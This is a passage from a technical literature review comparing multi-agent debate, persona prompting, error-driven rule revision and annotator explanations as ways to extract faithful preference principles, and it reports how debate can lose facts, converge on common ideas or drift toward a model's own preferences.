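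Personas made debate worse, especially when they were nearly identical. Teams with three nearly identical personas scored 7.3 points lower on commonsense questions than a debate without personas. The most varied teams recovered some of the loss, so the harm did not come from agents being too different from one another. The personas were deliberately strange (one was a Zen master who spoke in koans), so these results may not apply to a sensible editor or food-safety expert. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long debates could silently exceed the amount of text a model could read. Before they fixed this, debate appeared to trail sampling by 1.8 points. Debates about pairs of long stories could easily have the same problem.

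Equal budgets are also hard to define. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) requested the same number of reasoning tokens for one agent as for a sequence of agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on one benchmark, the single agent scored 55.1% at 1,000 tokens and the sequence scored 50.7%. At 100 tokens, the sequence led by 46.2% to 33.3%, but it also wrote almost four times as many visible words, so the actual budgets were not equal.

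Debate does better in some tests. *MADIAVE* (2025) gave GPT-4o ten calls to extract attributes that were implied rather than stated. In the Home category, two agents debating for five rounds reached 85.8%, compared with 83.2% for a majority vote.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, found that ordinary debate beat a vote over 20 samples at a matched budget, by 74.8% to 71.6% with Qwen3-4B and by 60.1% to 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. Most of Qwen's gain came from 60 questions about morality, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Their explanation is more useful here than the averages. Debate has something to gain when at least one agent starts with the right answer and the majority is wrong, which they call recoverable headroom. The gain over a vote is

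$$\text{headroom}\times\text{recovery rate}+\text{new correct answers}-\text{damage}$$

where damage means questions that the vote had right and the debate got wrong. For one group of four Qwen agents, chosen because their answers complemented one another, the initial vote was right on 72.3% of questions and at least one agent was right on 84.0%, which left 11.7 points of headroom. After five rounds and a final judgement, accuracy was 76.3%, a net gain of 4 points. But by then at least one agent gave the right answer on only 76.3% of questions, so debate had improved the vote and removed correct minority answers.

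When extraction keeps every agent's reasons, debate cannot help by saving a correct minority from being outvoted, because there is no vote. It would have to find reasons that independent calls miss, or help the later steps choose among the reasons. Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that debate could help with choosing. They removed the stated answers from agents' arguments and found that correct arguments moved a model towards the right answer more than equally long wrong ones did. So the models could partly recognise good reasoning, at least on academic questions. It is unclear whether they could also recognise a person's actual reason among several plausible ones. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) studies opinion questions with no unique correct answer, but it does not evaluate the quality of the answers.

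### Writing rules for a simulated society

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, May 2026) compared deliberation with evolutionary search as ways to write a constitution. The constitutions are rules for groups of agents, and are meant to improve the group's performance rather than reflect what people prefer.

Six agents, all running on GPT-OSS-120B, acted in three simulated environments. In a grid world, two teams gathered resources for building projects. In a public goods game, agents chose how much to put into a shared pool, which the game multiplied and divided equally. In a trading game, agents exchanged goods without knowing what the others needed. Every ten turns, an overseer removed the worst-performing agent.

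Groups using deliberation began with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose two amendments, which passed by majority vote. The evolutionary search, developed by Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, worked before the game began. A model changed candidate constitutions over 30 iterations, simulations scored each version, and the search kept the better ones. The winning constitution then stayed fixed. The stability score is

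$$S=\max(0,\ 0.5P+0.3V-0.2C)$$

where $P$ is productivity, $V$ the share of agents that survive and $C$ the amount of conflict. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

| Environment | No constitution | Deliberation | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Public goods | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Evolution did significantly better in the first two environments, and there were no significant differences in the trading environment. The ranking changed when Niranjani and colleagues altered the shared pool so that contributions lost value. Agents given the evolved rules were still instructed to contribute everything and scored 0.48, while deliberating agents could adapt and scored 0.54.

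The experiment provides little evidence about whether arguing helps, because Niranjani and colleagues switched off the software's debate phase, so the agents proposed rules and voted immediately. The search also had advantages over these agents, since its prompt contained the scoring formula and it could try out many constitutions before the game that counted. Its success is better evidence for testing rules against results, which ICAI already does with recorded preferences.

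Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the difference to punishment. Evolution produced a rule that agents should pay to punish anyone who contributed too little, while none of the 30 deliberating groups proposed such a rule. The researchers think agents that govern themselves are reluctant to punish their own members. But the conflict score in the public goods game, which they define in their appendix by spending on punishment, was zero in every run. The agents apparently never punished anyone, so the rule could have worked only as a threat.

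### An experiment that would isolate debate

A fair test would vary only the explanation step. The table uses the token counts above and assumes that agents reread their own answers. Each condition after the first takes roughly as much compute as 12 ordinary calls.

| Condition | What happens for each comparison | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | A model explains the choice once | 1 |
| Independent passes | The same prompt runs repeatedly, with no exchange | 12 |
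| Independent persona passes | Three personas explain the choice four times each, with no exchange | 12 |
| Self-critique | One agent repeatedly rereads and revises its explanation | 10 |
| Debate without personas | Three agents explain, read and revise twice | 9 |
| Debate with personas | Three personas do the same | 9 |

A single pass uses less compute than the other methods unless the model gets a much larger reasoning allowance. Researchers could test it with the usual allowance, as the ordinary baseline, and again with the full compute budget.

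The independent persona passes are essential, since persona debate could beat plain repeated sampling simply because the personas look for different things. If persona debate also beats the independent passes, the exchange itself probably helped. But if self-critique does as well as debate, a second look may be enough, and the other agents may be unnecessary.

For free-form answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing debate with independent calls followed by one call that reads all their outputs. Every condition should therefore end with the same merging call, which keeps at most five distinct reasons per comparison so that longer output alone doesn't give any method an advantage. For debates, this call should receive the initial explanations as well as the final ones, since the agents may drop a useful reason during the debate.

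One dataset should have planted principles, so that researchers know the right answer. Some should be arbitrary, like the preference for cats over dogs, because a model could guess without looking at the labels that people prefer truthful answers. Others should be difficult in the ways real preferences are: a rule that matters in only 3% of comparisons, a rule that applies only to coding questions, and two rules that usually favour the same response. Researchers could count how many planted principles each method recovers and how many it reports that were not planted. They could also label a tenth of the comparisons at random. No principle lies behind those labels, so if a method explains them as confidently as the rest, its confidence is not evidence that its explanations are right.

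The other dataset should include the reasons people write down when they make their choices, which the models never see. Readers who do not know which method produced a principle would then judge whether it matches a stated reason. Planted rules are tidy and people's explanations are incomplete, so a method that did well on both datasets would be more convincing than one that did well on only one.

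The whole extraction should run several times with at least two models, one of them much stronger than those in most of these tests. Debate may help a stronger model less if it needs less prompting to find several reasons, or more if it is better at recognising a good objection.

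## Revising principles with errors and with people's own reasons

Personas that debate a comparison all see the same two responses and, at most, the same label, so their discussion adds no evidence about the annotator. Other ways of revising principles add evidence by showing a model the comparisons where a draft principle fails, the cases where the model's judgement differs from people's, or the reasons people wrote down.

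### Rewriting principles that fail

ICAI+, the revised version of ICAI from Clifford and colleagues, changes only the discovery step. It begins by setting aside 100 labelled comparisons for calibration. The discoverer proposes principles much as in ICAI, and the annotator model applies each one to the calibration comparisons in turn. What happens to a principle depends on how it does there. These are the usual limits:

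| Result on the calibration comparisons | What ICAI+ does |
|---|---|
| Applies to fewer than 2% or 4% of them, depending on the model | Discards the principle |
| Right less than 55% of the time when it applies | Discards the principle |
| Right 55% to 65% of the time | Has the discoverer rewrite it, then tests the new version |
| Right more than 65% of the time | Keeps the principle |

The process continues until there are 50 principles. ICAI+ can discard a principle before checking it against all 100 comparisons, which saves model calls, but it waits for at least five votes before judging the principle's accuracy.

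With only five votes, an uncommon reason has a better chance of surviving than under ICAI's default filter, but its survival depends largely on luck. For example, the rule in favour of formal language, which the default filter would remove, applied to 5.4% of PRISM comparisons and matched people's choices in 61.9% of those. If it applied to exactly five of the 100 calibration comparisons, ICAI+ would discard it about 29% of the time (two or fewer right), rewrite it 34% of the time (three right) and keep it unchanged 37% of the time.

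To rewrite a principle, the discoverer receives it with some comparisons the principle got wrong and some it got right. The discoverer is prompted to add conditions or exceptions that correct the errors without spoiling the correct results. In a made-up example, "select the response that gives specific examples" applies to 40 calibration comparisons and is right on 24, or 60%. Eight of the 40 come from users who asked for a short answer, and the principle is wrong on seven of those. After seeing a few of these failures, the discoverer adds "unless the user asks for a short answer".

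The annotator model could apply the new version in two ways. If it treats the eight requests as outside the principle, the principle is right on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). If it treats the exception as favouring the response with fewer examples, the principle is right on 30 of 40 (75%). ICAI+ would keep the principle either way.

Henneking and Beger said ICAI could not reliably extract rules like this one because they depend on the request. An ICAI+ constitution for AlpacaEval contains several, including one that favours concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Some of the exceptions are useless, though. Another principle favours accurate instructions that the user can follow, but its exception, that accuracy should come first when correctness is the main concern, only recommends accuracy again.

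A persona in a debate could also have suggested an exception for short answers, along with several other exceptions that sound just as sensible. The failures help the discoverer choose among them. They can also mislead it, because some labels are close to arbitrary and the discoverer is prompted for a correction regardless. A model may well find an exception that fits three random labels. ICAI+ then tests the new version on the same 100 comparisons, including the ones the discoverer has just read, so the score is probably too high. The results below come from separate test data and do not have this problem.

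### What the rewriting achieved

Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI+ in the same 18 configurations as ICAI.

| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with model judge, ICAI | Agreement with model judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
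| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

The majority vote improved in 16 of the 18 configurations, and both exceptions used GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model. The judge's one-point gain is much less certain. It averaged about three points on AlpacaEval, which has only 128 test comparisons, and roughly zero on the other two datasets. A paired test across the 18 configurations put the majority vote's gain well beyond chance, but not the judge's.

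So the revision mainly helped the executors that rely only on the principles. A developer can now use a majority vote, and trace each decision to particular principles, while losing about one point of accuracy instead of four. The judge may have gained little because it was already using its own preferences where the principles were vague.

The results also show that covering more comparisons can matter little. The judge barely improved from ICAI to ICAI+, even though the average selected principle applied to about 17% of test comparisons under ICAI and 50% under ICAI+. The average principle's accuracy rose from about 60% to 62%.

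Rewriting accounts for only part of the gain. To separate its effect from that of filtering, Clifford and colleagues took 12 rewritten principles and 12 that had passed the filter unchanged, and compared majority votes over ten principles from each set. The rewritten principles did significantly better. The way the researchers selected the final 30 principles also matters, because they chose from 100 candidates for ICAI and 50 for ICAI+, and a larger pool gives more chances to fit the training labels by luck. When they ranked principles by individual score instead of searching for the best majority vote, ICAI+'s lead shrank from 4.3 points to 3.2.

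With the new principles, different models agreed about as often as before on which response a principle favoured, but less often on whether it applied at all (80.9%, down from 82.8%). Clifford and colleagues attribute this to the principles' greater complexity and say that most of the decline comes from GPT-5.4-nano. The exceptions may contribute, since "unless" can mean either that a principle doesn't apply or that it favours the opposite response.

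ICAI+ made fewer model calls overall than ICAI. A run took about 2,000 calls to discover principles and 5,000 to apply them, compared with 100 and 10,000 for ICAI. A persona debate with nine calls for each of PRISM's 800 training comparisons would take 7,200 calls before testing any principles. Even if debate beats the original ICAI, it may still do worse than ICAI+, which uses fewer calls.

### Agents that edit without arguing

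Several agents can also revise a constitution together without debating it. *MAC*, short for Multi-Agent Constitutional Learning (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, March 2026), divides the work among four agents. It learns rules from labelled examples of a task instead of preferences, and its main task is marking private information in documents. One rule it learned for court documents is to mark specific dates of births, deaths and other personal events, but not vague references such as "on a day in June".

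MAC starts with an empty list of rules and repeats these steps:

1. An annotator agent applies the current rules to a batch of eight documents.
2. A program compares its output with the labels and lists the phrases it missed or marked wrongly.
3. A decision agent reads these errors, chooses whether to add, edit or remove a rule, and gives a reason.
4. If the choice is to add a rule, a creator agent drafts it. If the choice is to edit one, an editor agent rewrites it.
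5. The annotator processes the same batch with the changed list. MAC keeps the change only if the score rises. Otherwise it tries again a set number of times, then goes back to the old list.

After each pass through the training documents, MAC tests the list on separate documents and finally returns the version that did best on them.

The score, F1, combines the share of marked phrases that are correct with the share of private phrases that the agent found. Thareja and colleagues compared MAC with GEPA and MIPRO, two methods that optimise a prompt as free text, and with ready-made taggers. These are the F1 scores with Qwen2.5-14B:

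| Documents | MAC | GEPA | MIPRO | Best ready-made tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 67.3 | 50.1 | 44.3 | 57.3 |
| Financial | 45.5 | 28.8 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| Healthcare | 26.7 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 12.0 |

Across three model sizes, MAC beat both prompt optimisers in eight of nine cases. It lost to them on healthcare documents with the smallest model, which had to distinguish 49 types of private information. In a separate test, a 3B model had to split a request into several calls to software tools. MAC raised its accuracy from 82% to 87.5%, compared with 86% for GEPA and 84.5% for MIPRO.

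These scores are uncertain because each domain had only 16 test documents. Thareja and colleagues also tested giving the annotator retrieved examples along with the rules. With no examples, that setup should be the same as ordinary MAC, but the 14B model scored about 16 on healthcare documents, below both competitors, instead of 26.7. The budgets may not have been equal either. Each method had 480 passes, but MAC uses all 480 to process its training batches once per round. It also processes a batch again for every change it tests, so it probably used about twice as many.

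MAC's agents have different jobs and do not debate rules with each other. The creator follows the decision agent's reason without questioning it, and the result is kept or discarded based on the score. MAC's success is therefore evidence for correcting rules with labelled errors, but not evidence about whether debate helps. The main experiments also do not show that dividing the work helps, because they do not include a single agent that does all four jobs.

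Using MAC on preferences would require larger batches. A document contains many phrases, so eight documents can give a fairly detailed score, while eight comparisons give only eight right or wrong answers. If a useless rule changes two of those answers, and each change is equally likely to fix or break an answer, the score rises a quarter of the time. With three retries, MAC would accept one of these rules 68% of the time. The later validation test might catch the mistake, but only if it used many more comparisons.

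### Learning where a judge differs from people

ICAI+ and MAC use the errors of particular principles. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) also uses the errors that a model judge makes by itself. The task is to predict which of two pieces of generated code people prefer, or whether they call it a tie. The code includes web pages and games, so the better program is not always obvious even when both run correctly.

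CriterAlign writes new criteria for each comparison and has a judge decide which response better meets each one. The judge can also answer that the responses tie or that there is too little evidence to decide. When a criterion produces a tie, a model splits it into at most two narrower criteria. For example, if two web pages tie on "looks professional", the narrower criteria might be "has more readable text" and "has better-aligned buttons". CriterAlign then repeats each judgement with the responses in reverse order and discards any criterion whose verdict changes. A final judge weighs the rest.

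The human evidence comes from a separate training set, about a fifth of the data. A judge first predicts each choice and explains its prediction. Another model sees the actual choice and guesses the person's reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reads all these records together and writes guidance on which of people's concerns the judge tends to overlook or overrate. Some of it applies to all tasks, and some to only one category, such as web design.

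Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge and 3,785 test comparisons.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One overall judgement, no criteria | 60.4% |
| Criteria, with each response scored separately | 55.0% |
| Criteria, with the responses compared directly | 61.8% |
| + splitting tied criteria | 62.2% |
| + general guidance | 63.6% |
| + discarding verdicts that depend on order | 64.6% |
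| + guidance for each category | 66.3% |

The largest change came from comparing the responses directly, as ICAI already does. After that, splitting tied criteria added 0.4 points, or about 15 comparisons. This gain could easily be chance unless the two versions differed on fewer than about 60 of the 3,785 comparisons. The two kinds of guidance together added 3.1 points. Even without any criteria, guidance raised the accuracy of the single overall judgement from 60.4% to 64.4%.

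The contrast fits the limit on debate that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes. A model that splits a tied criterion re-examines the same two programs, much as debating personas would. The guidance draws on hundreds of human choices and is selected to add information the judge lacked. Similarly, in the original ICAI results, constitutions helped most when people's preferences differed from the judge's.

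Li and colleagues call the guessed reasons "human" rationales, but the people who voted did not write them. Like an ICAI explanation, each one could be wrong even when it fits the choice. Looking for gaps that recur across many comparisons should remove some of these mistakes, but would not remove those the model makes every time.

### Features without explanations

All of these methods ask a model to explain choices or write rules at some point, but in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) find patterns in the texts first. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, an embedding model turns both responses into lists of numbers, and the method subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes its input with a small number of active features, then breaks the difference down into features that people can interpret. One feature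 might correspond to using headers, and another to refusing a request.

Logistic regression then estimates how much each feature affects people's choices. In its simplest form,

$$P(\text{A chosen})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_j \beta_j z_j}}$$

where $z_j$ measures how much more of feature $j$ response A has than response B, and $\beta_j$ is the weight that annotators give it. A positive weight means they tend to pick the response with more of the feature.

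This separates the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its annotators express, whereas a constitution mixes them together. If the two responses almost never differ in humour, $z_j$ for humour stays near zero and the data cannot show whether people like jokes. If the responses often differ in humour and $\beta_j$ is still near zero, people probably did not care much about it. In both cases, a constitution would omit humour and a persona could argue for it.

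A few features accounted for much of the preference signal in the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues studied. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, apparently an earlier version of the work, reports that five to ten concepts did so in each of six datasets. If this holds more widely, a debate that produces 30 principles may be describing the same few tendencies several times.

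The method also found that visitors to Chatbot Arena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, which improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. They also gave individual annotators their own weights for subjective features, which improved predictions on the Community Alignment dataset. *PRISM-X* (2026) cites another of their findings, that Reddit users prefer informal responses while PRISM's participants dislike them. This is consistent with the result for formal language on PRISM from ICAI, a very different method.

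The regression still finds only correlations, so it cannot separate headers from completeness if the two always occur together. The method also depends on what the embeddings capture. In the rice example, they would probably capture the presence of a numbered list more reliably than the correctness of the storage times.

### Reasons that annotators wrote

Annotators' explanations of their own choices are the most direct new evidence. *Beyond Preferences*, from a team at Duke University, uses them in a method called Grounded Constitutional AI. The team started with HelpSteer2, the dataset with written explanations that includes the "flurk in my glooben" comparison. GPT-4.1-mini turned each explanation into one or more general principles. The method then clustered the principles and had a model summarise the five most central ones in each cluster, whereas ICAI picks one from each cluster at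 random.

To rank the summaries, the team tested them against the recorded choices with the score

$$\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{relevant}+9}$$

where "relevant" is the number of comparisons to which the principle applies. The added 9 penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right on 9 of 10 comparisons scores 0.47, and one that is right on 70 of 100 scores 0.64.

Five of the final constitution's ten principles come from these explanations. The other five come from PRISM, whose participants described in general terms how they thought AI should behave. The team added them because choices between ordinary responses rarely involve serious risks. In a keyword count, fairness came up in 11.5% of PRISM's statements and 0.7% of HelpSteer2's explanations, while safety came up in 10.7% of PRISM's statements and 2.5% of HelpSteer2's explanations. Debating HelpSteer2's comparisons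 would not make these concerns more common in the data, although a persona might raise them anyway.

The method never tests the general principles against recorded choices. It ranks them by how closely the statements in each principle's cluster agree. This ranking makes sense for a constitution meant to guide a model, but it isn't evidence that the principles explain anyone's preferences. People may also reward something other than what they say they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) studies how the two are related.

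The team then showed 51 people the new constitution and one from ICAI, each with ten principles.

| Question | Preferred Grounded Constitutional AI | Preferred ICAI | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Governing AI in the United States | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The preference is strong, but it disappeared when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time. On all nine questions, the average rating was slightly higher for ICAI's principles. The team reports a significant difference only for fairness, where the gap was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. However, the interval it gives for resistance to misuse also just excludes zero.

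The team concludes that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. There is also a simpler explanation. ICAI's list includes one principle favouring a detailed answer, another favouring detailed content, and two favouring clear structure. Each seems reasonable alone, and most average ratings were above four out of five, which left little room for differences. Only someone who reads the whole list can see that it is repetitive and leaves out honesty and harm.

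The survey does not show how much the annotators' reasons contributed. When participants explained their preferences, all 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution. Its principles about avoiding harmful information and acting without bias read like PRISM's general statements, so the PRISM half may account for most of those answers. The two methods also differ in how they cluster and summarise principles. A cleaner test would leave PRISM out and run the new method twice, once with the annotators' explanations and once with explanations written by a model. Even then, participants could say which list they liked but not which was faithful to the original choices, because they did not make those choices.

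The choice of constitution made little difference to standard benchmarks. The team trained two versions of Mistral-7B, one on each constitution. The models scored 62.4% and 62.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 42.3% and 42.7% on BBQ, a test of social bias. They differed much more on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the answers from the model trained on the new constitution and 37% from the ICAI model. One would expect this difference when only one list mentions harm, and it again does not separate the effect of the annotators' reasons from that of the general principles.

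Written explanations also have limits. One published explanation is divided into "Helpfulness" and "Clarity", so the annotator may have been filling in expected categories instead of recalling what decided the choice. A model also has to generalise the explanation, and can lose part of its meaning. But this approach starts from what a person said about the comparison, and ICAI and persona debate do not.

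Few preference datasets include explanations. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM's participants sometimes gave written feedback on a whole conversation, while Community Alignment's sometimes gave it on an individual comparison. Community Alignment has 233,000 comparisons from five countries, so even occasional feedback could be enough for an experiment. Researchers could use some of the explanations to write principles, then check whether those principles match the remaining explanations better than principles from a debate run without explanations.

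## How debate can distort the principles

Even with unlimited model calls, debate could make a constitution less faithful. Agents may talk one another out of a reason the annotator had, or agree on one that nobody had. The relevant experiments used creative tasks, moral dilemmas, news and opinion questions. None extracted principles, so any conclusion about constitutions is an inference from those other tasks.

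### Agents that settle on one idea

In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate makes a model's ideas more alike. Each prompt asked for a research idea based on one keyword, an essay on a controversial topic, a way to solve a practical problem with a few household objects, or a piece of creative writing. Five agents running the same model each wrote an answer, then read the others' answers and revised their own twice. The same model then picked the best final answer. The researchers ran this process 15 times per prompt and compared the final answers from different runs.

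They describe two ways agents can lose their differences during debate. The first is identity drift, where agents with identical prompts differ at first only by chance and so have no reason to keep to their own approach as they read the others' answers. The second is majority pull, where every agent reads every answer, so the most common idea appears several times and displaces the rest. In a debate about the tyrant queen, a comedy-writer persona gives an agent some protection against identity drift, but the agent may still stop mentioning humour if the other four all mention clarity.

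To measure diversity, they turn the answers into embeddings and calculate the Vendi score, roughly the number of different ideas in a set:

$$V=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between answers, divided by the number of answers. For five answers, the score is 1 if they are identical and 5 if they are unrelated. If three answers share one idea and the other two share an unrelated one, the nonzero $\lambda_i$ are 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is 1.96.

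The table shows quality out of 100, as rated by a much larger model, followed by diversity. The debating model was Gemma-3-12B.

| Method | Research ideas | Essays | Practical problems | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.3 / 2.69 | 82.1 / 1.71 | 76.9 / 1.67 | 78.0 / 2.64 |
| One agent revising its answer | 81.8 / 2.72 | 83.9 / 1.77 | 78.9 / 1.67 | 80.2 / 2.57 |
| Best of five, no debate | 76.3 / 2.66 | 82.4 / 1.72 | 77.4 / 1.66 | 80.9 / 2.61 |
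| Debate | 82.5 / 2.44 | 84.9 / 1.68 | 81.1 / 1.60 | 84.3 / 2.58 |
| Debate with personas | 81.9 / 2.70 | 85.0 / 1.75 | 81.0 / 1.68 | 84.1 / 2.65 |
| Creative-MAD | 82.2 / 3.51 | 85.1 / 1.92 | 80.2 / 1.82 | 84.2 / 2.98 |

When Gemma generated research ideas (the LiveIdeaBench benchmark), debate raised quality by seven points and cut diversity from 2.69 to 2.44. Picking the best of five separate answers left diversity almost unchanged, so the debate itself caused most of the drop. But this was by far the largest drop in the main tests. Diversity fell by 0.03 to 0.07 for Gemma on the other three tasks and for Qwen3-8B on all four. Those drops are close to the variation between sets of runs. Lengthening Qwen's debates about research ideas from one round to five made the trade-off clearer, raising quality from 69.9 to 78.0 and lowering diversity from 2.54 to 2.38.

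The personas were an economist, a psychologist, a lawyer, a doctor and a historian. They brought diversity back to about the level of a single answer because they started further apart, but during the debate they converged about as fast as agents with no personas. This is the most relevant finding for Democratic ICAI because it suggests that different personas alone will not preserve different reasons through several rounds.

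Nguyen and colleagues propose a remedy called Creative-MAD. It gives each agent a way of thinking (analytical, emotional, critical, analogical or practical) instead of a profession, and repeats it in every round. It also shows each agent only the two answers least like its own, which cut the input by about 30%. Diversity on research ideas rose to 3.51 with Gemma and 3.04 with Qwen. Qwen's diversity was 2.47 in ordinary debate and 2.75 when agents saw the two most similar answers rather than the two least similar, so about half of its gain did not depend on choosing distant answers.

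Creative-MAD mostly maintained quality, though Qwen's research ideas scored 2.5 points lower than with ordinary debate. In a small test with 40 prompts, people found Creative-MAD's answers more varied for 35 and had no clear preference on quality. Some of the variety came from answers that ignored the task. In one debate, the agents were asked how to carry an antique lamp that was too big for a backpack, but their answer discussed the lamp's value and didn't explain how to carry it.

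The instructions may also contribute to the convergence, because the debate prompt tells agents to combine the best elements of the other ideas into a stronger one. A prompt that asked each agent for a reason the others had missed might give quite different results. Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that separate debates can produce diverse results only if the agents within each debate stay diverse. Its main step is doubtful, because five debates could each end in complete agreement on a different idea.

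If the same thing happened in principle extraction, debates about different comparisons would tend to end with the same few reasons. Clustering would then combine the near-duplicates, and an uncommon reason such as humour might never be tested against the labels. Showing agents the explanations least like their own would be an easy way to counter this, and the later test should remove most explanations that drift as far as the one about the lamp. The gain in quality is less likely to carry over, because the raters rewarded originality, and the most original explanation of a choice may be the one least likely to have occurred to the annotator.

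### Details that drop out

Convergence does more harm when the shared answer leaves out important information. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that it often does. They used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news articles. GPT-5 broke each one into short factual statements and marked those that could change someone's judgement (human checkers agreed with about 77% of these marks). Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a Reddit poster was wrong. After every round, a model listed the facts that still appeared in the agents' messages.

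The table shows the share of the news articles' critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned. In the first three rows, all the agents used the same model and read everyone's messages.

| Agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |
| One of each | 84.6% | 67.2% | 59.8% |

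Some of this loss would happen without a debate, since models often shorten their views when asked to restate them. But GPT-4.1 agents lost only 19.2% of the critical facts over three rounds when they couldn't read one another's responses, versus 67.8% in the discussion. The facts that survived were more abstract than those that disappeared (2.73 versus 2.33 on a five-point scale).

If debate dropped specifics from a constitution, its rules would lose their conditions. Suppose agents debate the rule "select the response that gives specific examples, unless the user asks for a short answer". After three rounds, they may all support giving examples and no longer mention the exception. The shorter rule sounds reasonable and applies to more comparisons, but it is wrong when the user asks for a short answer. Something like this happened in the 2023 forum proposal, where the merged constitution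 left out gender equality though nobody had argued against it.

The loss would probably be smaller when agents debate a single comparison, because every agent can reread both responses. In the experiment, each agent began with only part of the evidence, so the closest parallel in principle extraction would be agents that each study different comparisons and then discuss what they found.

In Wan and colleagues' study, GPT-5 judged that the facts still mentioned by any agent by the third round would together give a misleading picture of the issue in 64.5% of the dilemmas and 58.4% of the news articles. In a separate test with dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly, the group's final judgement was wrong 19.2% of the time. Almost any second procedure would have done somewhat worse on these cases, because the researchers had selected them for the single model's success. Even so, a group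 that starts with enough information to reach the right answer can lose that information during the debate.

The obvious remedies did little. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their answers apart but did not save many more facts, so agents can keep disagreeing while the debate loses content. A mixed group of three models scored 59.8%, only a few points above the average for the same models when each debated only copies of itself (53% to 56%, depending on which agents read which others' answers). Most of the apparent benefit over GPT-4.1 may come from including two models that lose fewer facts anyway.

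Wan and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, keeping shared records of evidence and explicitly tracking caveats. Principle extraction could adopt both quite easily. A program would list every reason and exception the agents proposed, along with the comparisons each came from. Agents could add or reword entries, but an entry would be removed only if it failed a test against the labels.

### The pull of the model's own preferences

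The groups in these discussions tended to settle on the answer the model gives when asked directly. Wan and colleagues assigned the agents' starting positions, but the majority view after the debate still matched each model's direct answer to the same question in 59% to 76% of cases.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* finds that agents rarely change their answers. Groups of two or three recent models discussed 50 survey questions, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. An agent's final choice matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the group. The agents probably changed so little because they chose their own starting positions and so already held the model's preferred view. This would reconcile the result with the drift in agents that were assigned a view, since those agents were moving back towards the preferred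 one.

This could seriously damage a constitution. If agents drift towards the model's own preferences, debate would tend to remove unusual preferences, which are where ICAI's principles helped most. For example, if PRISM's Mistral-7b group really did want short answers, agents that all favour thorough answers might explain away the group's choices. Testing principles against the labels offers some protection, but only if a principle about brevity is still there to be tested.

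### Agreement on request

Agents' stated agreement depends heavily on their instructions, which would be a further problem for a method that ranks reasons by how many agents support them. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, each agent labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering. When told to look for common ground, agents strongly agreed in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies. When told to stress-test each position, they strongly agreed in 9.5% to 19.3%. A judge model that saw neither the labels nor the instructions mostly rated the replies the same way, so the instructions changed the replies themselves as well as the labels.

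Even with no instruction about tone, three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra strongly agreed with one another in 92.4% of replies. So if all the personas endorse "select the clearer story", that is very weak evidence that readers cared about clarity. The same personas might have seemed to disagree under another prompt, without having learned anything different about the readers.

Ordering agents to disagree did not help much either. When one agent had private instructions to oppose the message it was answering, the other agent changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% otherwise. Agents mostly changed their choice when they conceded a point. In one example, an agent changed its answer after another pointed out that people ordinarily read the survey question in a way it had not considered.

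These figures measure choices, but a constitution consists of reasons, which can change while the choice stays the same. In the discussion about university education, two agents completely disagreed with the statement from the start. After one objected to the other's claim that university is a fundamental right, the second agent kept its answer but dropped the claim. In the same study, two of the models also rated their own earlier positions after reading an objection. Qwen3.8-27B usually went from complete to partial endorsement (46 of 55 cases), while Inkling usually did not change its rating (44 of 52). So debate may well alter the reasons that go into a constitution, for better or worse.

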